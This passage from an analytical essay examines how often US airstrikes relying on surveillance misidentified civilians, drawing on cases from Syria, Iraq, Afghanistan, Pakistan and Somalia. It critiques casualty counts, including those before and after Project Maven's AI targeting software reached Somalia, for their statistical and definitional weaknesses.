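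In some of the recorded cases, the error clearly came from interpreting behaviour. In November 2016 a special operations task force was looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa. It saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. Two trucks left the compound, stopped at ISIS checkpoints, visited a building with past links to ISIS and came back. The force hit one truck, thought it saw a second explosion and took this as proof of explosives, then bombed three buildings. Reviewers later found no ammonium nitrate and concluded that the apparent second explosion had been a reflection from a nearby building. Images spanning six months showed that the compound was probably a cotton gin. The reviewers accepted that two civilians had died, although online reports had put the number at nine.

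More history corrected the mistake in that case, because six months of images could show what kind of work went on in the compound, while a few hours of following trucks could not. The task force still called the cotton gin a legitimate target, arguing that ISIS controlled most of Syria's cotton, so the military did not fully agree that it had made an error.

A strike on two homes in Mosul in September 2015 killed four civilians. According to Hathaway and Khan, the team had seen up to seven men outside, some of whom opened a gate for arriving cars, and inferred that ISIS was controlling access. Nobody saw a weapon. According to the review, ISIS often hid its weapons, so their absence "would not have been considered unusual". On that reasoning, the absence of weapons did not weaken the inference, though a visible gun would have strengthened it. More video might have revealed women and domestic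 activity, according to the review.

The strike on Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, fits two rows of the table. In July 2016 a task force bombed what it believed were three staging areas and reported killing 85 fighters. Villagers told The Times that about 200 people had walked to four houses at the edge of the hamlet every night for a month to escape the fighting. They had heard drones for weeks and assumed the coalition knew they were there. Khan documented more than 120 dead civilians, while the military accepted between seven and 24. If the villagers' account is right, the gathering was a regular pattern that observers could have learned from the air, and the task force took it for preparation for an attack.

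Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, has coded the same assessments. Airwars (2023) published selected excerpts and announced a fuller analysis with researchers at four universities. In one excerpt, coalition forces watched a building in Raqqa for six hours in December 2016, wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians. In another, from May 2017, they attacked a vehicle because of its speed, killing two people, both children. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate patterns, so the selection can't be used to calculate an error rate.

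At the sites The Times visited, Khan found misidentification just as often in strikes planned far ahead as in those aimed at a sudden threat, even though planned strikes could draw on weeks or months of video. But if there were only six incidents altogether, an even split means about three of each, which is too few to show that planning makes no difference.

### Who counts as a civilian

The definition of a civilian can change a result more than any statistical method. In 2019 US aircraft bombed a crowd at Baghuz, in Syria. Hathaway and Khan recount that Central Command later said the strikes had killed 16 fighters and four civilians. It left another 60 dead unclassified, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. On the military's count, 5 per cent of the 80 dead were civilians. If all 60 unclassified dead were also civilians, the share was 80 per cent.

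The Times left the wives and children of ISIS fighters out of its tolls because it could not easily verify their details, so its counts are conservative. Even so, it found nearly twice as many dead civilians as the military had accepted, except where the military had relied on earlier investigations by journalists or charities.

Airwars counted at least 8,198 civilian deaths across the whole coalition campaign in Iraq and Syria, while the coalition admitted 1,437. Airwars includes reports from local sources that the military has not accepted, and grades them by strength. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* defines a report as "fair" if two or more credible sources describe the harm and the suspected force was probably or certainly operating nearby. This rule is sensible for a group without access to classified video, but local sources may share one mistaken account, or may call a man a civilian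 without knowing that he belonged to ISIS.

### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, had access to the classified records that outside monitors lack. He studied air attacks in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 and found that a drone attack was ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than an attack by a crewed aircraft. He attributed the difference mainly to drone crews having received less training in how to avoid harming civilians.

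The denominator is engagements, which is better than allegations because it includes attacks that harmed no civilians. However, only the ratio between the two rates is public. It would be ten whether drones harmed civilians in 1 per cent of engagements and crewed aircraft in 0.1 per cent, or in 30 per cent and 3 per cent. The comparison also relies on the military's own records of who was a civilian, so it would omit a misidentified man whose case nobody reopened, whether a drone or a crewed aircraft attacked him.

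Classifying strikes by the aircraft that fired also hides some surveillance errors. In Uruzgan in 2010, a drone crew supplied much of the mistaken information, but helicopters fired the missiles. A comparison by aircraft type would count such an attack under crewed aircraft. Drones may also have been assigned harder targets, such as people in villages. If so, better training would close only part of the gap.

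The result still undercuts the common argument that drone crews will make fewer mistakes than a pilot passing overhead because they can watch for hours. If Lewis was right about training, the extra time did not make up for the crews' lack of training in what to look for.

### A stricter standard in Pakistan

Requiring more certainty before a strike might reduce errors even if analysts get no better at interpreting behaviour. Shyam Raman, Paul Lushenko and Sarah Kreps compared US drone strikes in Pakistan before and after the Obama administration adopted its near-certainty standard for civilian harm, and concluded that the standard had reduced civilian deaths.

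To credit a standard with saving lives, researchers have to estimate how many people would have died without it, taking into account that strikes in Pakistan were already becoming rarer after their peak in 2010. The result also depends on whether they measure total deaths or deaths per strike. Suppose that 100 strikes a year kill 50 civilians, and that after a change of rules 40 strikes kill 12. Deaths have fallen by 76 per cent, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, or 40 per cent. The fall per strike is a better measure of the care taken over each attack, though it could also come from choosing targets in places with fewer people.

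Researchers outside government have to rely largely on press reports to learn who died in Pakistan and whether they were civilians, and those reports rarely include what the analysts had believed about them. A fall in deaths could mean that analysts mistook fewer men for fighters, that they checked more carefully for families, or that commanders stopped ordering strikes in doubtful cases. All three would be welcome, but only the first would mean that analysts had become better at judging who is a fighter.

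### Somalia before and after Maven

In Somalia the rules changed in the opposite direction at about the time the US military began to use artificial intelligence there. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, compared the two years before and after the arrival of Project Maven's object-detection software. A second version of the article, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), dates the software's arrival at Baledogle airbase to December 2017, based on reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson.

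The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation. The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
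| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from a higher average toll per strike.

That higher toll could be partly due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear more than a quarter of the time. A count of deaths varies even more, because one bad strike can change it greatly. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (August 2026) reported that the Pentagon had acknowledged those deaths, from two attacks in Yemen in 2025.

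Several other things changed in Somalia around the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of the country an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near-certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on more of the work. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk in each. Because the designation came about nine months before Maven, the period before Maven mixes strict and loose rules, which makes it a poor baseline for measuring the effect of either Maven or the looser rules.

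The software may not even have been in use. Lawfare reports that special operators in Somalia found Maven's early software useless and disconnected it. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Those figures don't seem to describe Somalia, since the developers had used drone footage from there for training. But if the operators had switched the software off, it can't have raised or lowered civilian deaths. Which strikes Maven assisted remains classified.

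Shabibi acknowledges most of this. He concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the figures support that conclusion. They do not show that Maven caused the deaths, though a reader might infer this from the headline. Palantir told him that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the published figures do not support that claim either.

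He also describes one attack in which the software apparently did contribute. During the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in deciding who was inside.

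### Conflicting counts of the dead in Somalia

The Somali figures also depend heavily on who counts the deaths. In 2020 US Africa Command maintained that its attacks in Somalia over more than a decade had killed two civilians, a woman and a child hit near El Buur in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars counts at least 104 civilian deaths in the four years in the table. The 217 strikes killed an average of 0.01 civilians each on the command's count at the time, and about 0.5 on Airwars' count.

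Airwars' own totals also differ. On an archived page, Airwars estimates that US forces have killed between 91 and 167 civilians in Somalia in 37 incidents, counting only harm that the military confirmed or that local reports established fairly well. Its minimum for the whole campaign is lower than the 104 deaths that the November investigation gives for four years of it. The investigation must therefore have included weaker reports or used a later edition of the data. This need not bias the comparison if Airwars applied the same standard to both periods. But local reporting may have improved between them, in which case some of the increase would reflect better records.

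The one attack that the command acknowledged had followed months of what it called "target development", according to a later article by The Intercept. The Pentagon's investigation found that the crew had followed standard procedures. The counts don't separate this strike from hasty ones, so they can't show whether long surveillance made such deaths more or less likely.

### Which error rate can be stated

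Piper and Dyke, in a tally for Airwars, found that the United States had declared at least 91,340 strikes in seven conflict zones over twenty years. Khan puts the number in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan at more than 50,000 over about five years. Dividing the nine or so recorded misidentifications by Khan's total gives about 0.02 per cent, but that figure mainly measures how seldom the military records this kind of mistake. The nine cases come from less than half of the assessments, the files don't cover Afghanistan, which is included in the total, and the military's own strike logs were often incomplete or inaccurate.

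Some large counts, by contrast, probably include too few strikes that harmed no civilians. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on an investigation of 884 air operations that killed or wounded at least 3,336 civilians, or nearly four per operation. The investigators excluded disputed incidents and drew the operations from Airwars' data on civilian harm, a source likely to leave out harmless strikes. The average is therefore a poor guide to the harm done by a typical strike.

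Casualty files cover only people who were attacked, so even a complete count of wrongful strikes would leave out those who were watched and left alone. Suppose analysts watch 10,000 civilians and 500 fighters, and commanders attack 100 people, 20 of whom are civilians. Then 20 per cent of the attacks are wrong, although the analysts misjudged only 0.2 per cent of the civilians they watched. Comparing analysts with a program like SKYNET would require both figures, along with the number of fighters the analysts took for civilians.

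Estimating a usable error rate would require a random sample of strikes, chosen whether or not anyone had complained. Investigators would have to establish from independent evidence who the dead were, then compare this with what the team had believed and how long it had watched. The Pentagon has the strike records, video and chat logs needed for at least part of such a study, but its assessment forms have no boxes for the causes of an error.

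No published study gives an error rate for pattern-of-life analysis, either per strike or per person watched. The available figures cover only strikes in Iraq and Syria already known or believed to have harmed civilians. Misidentification accounted for 4 per cent of the cases that the military accepted and 17 per cent of the incidents that reporters examined on the ground.
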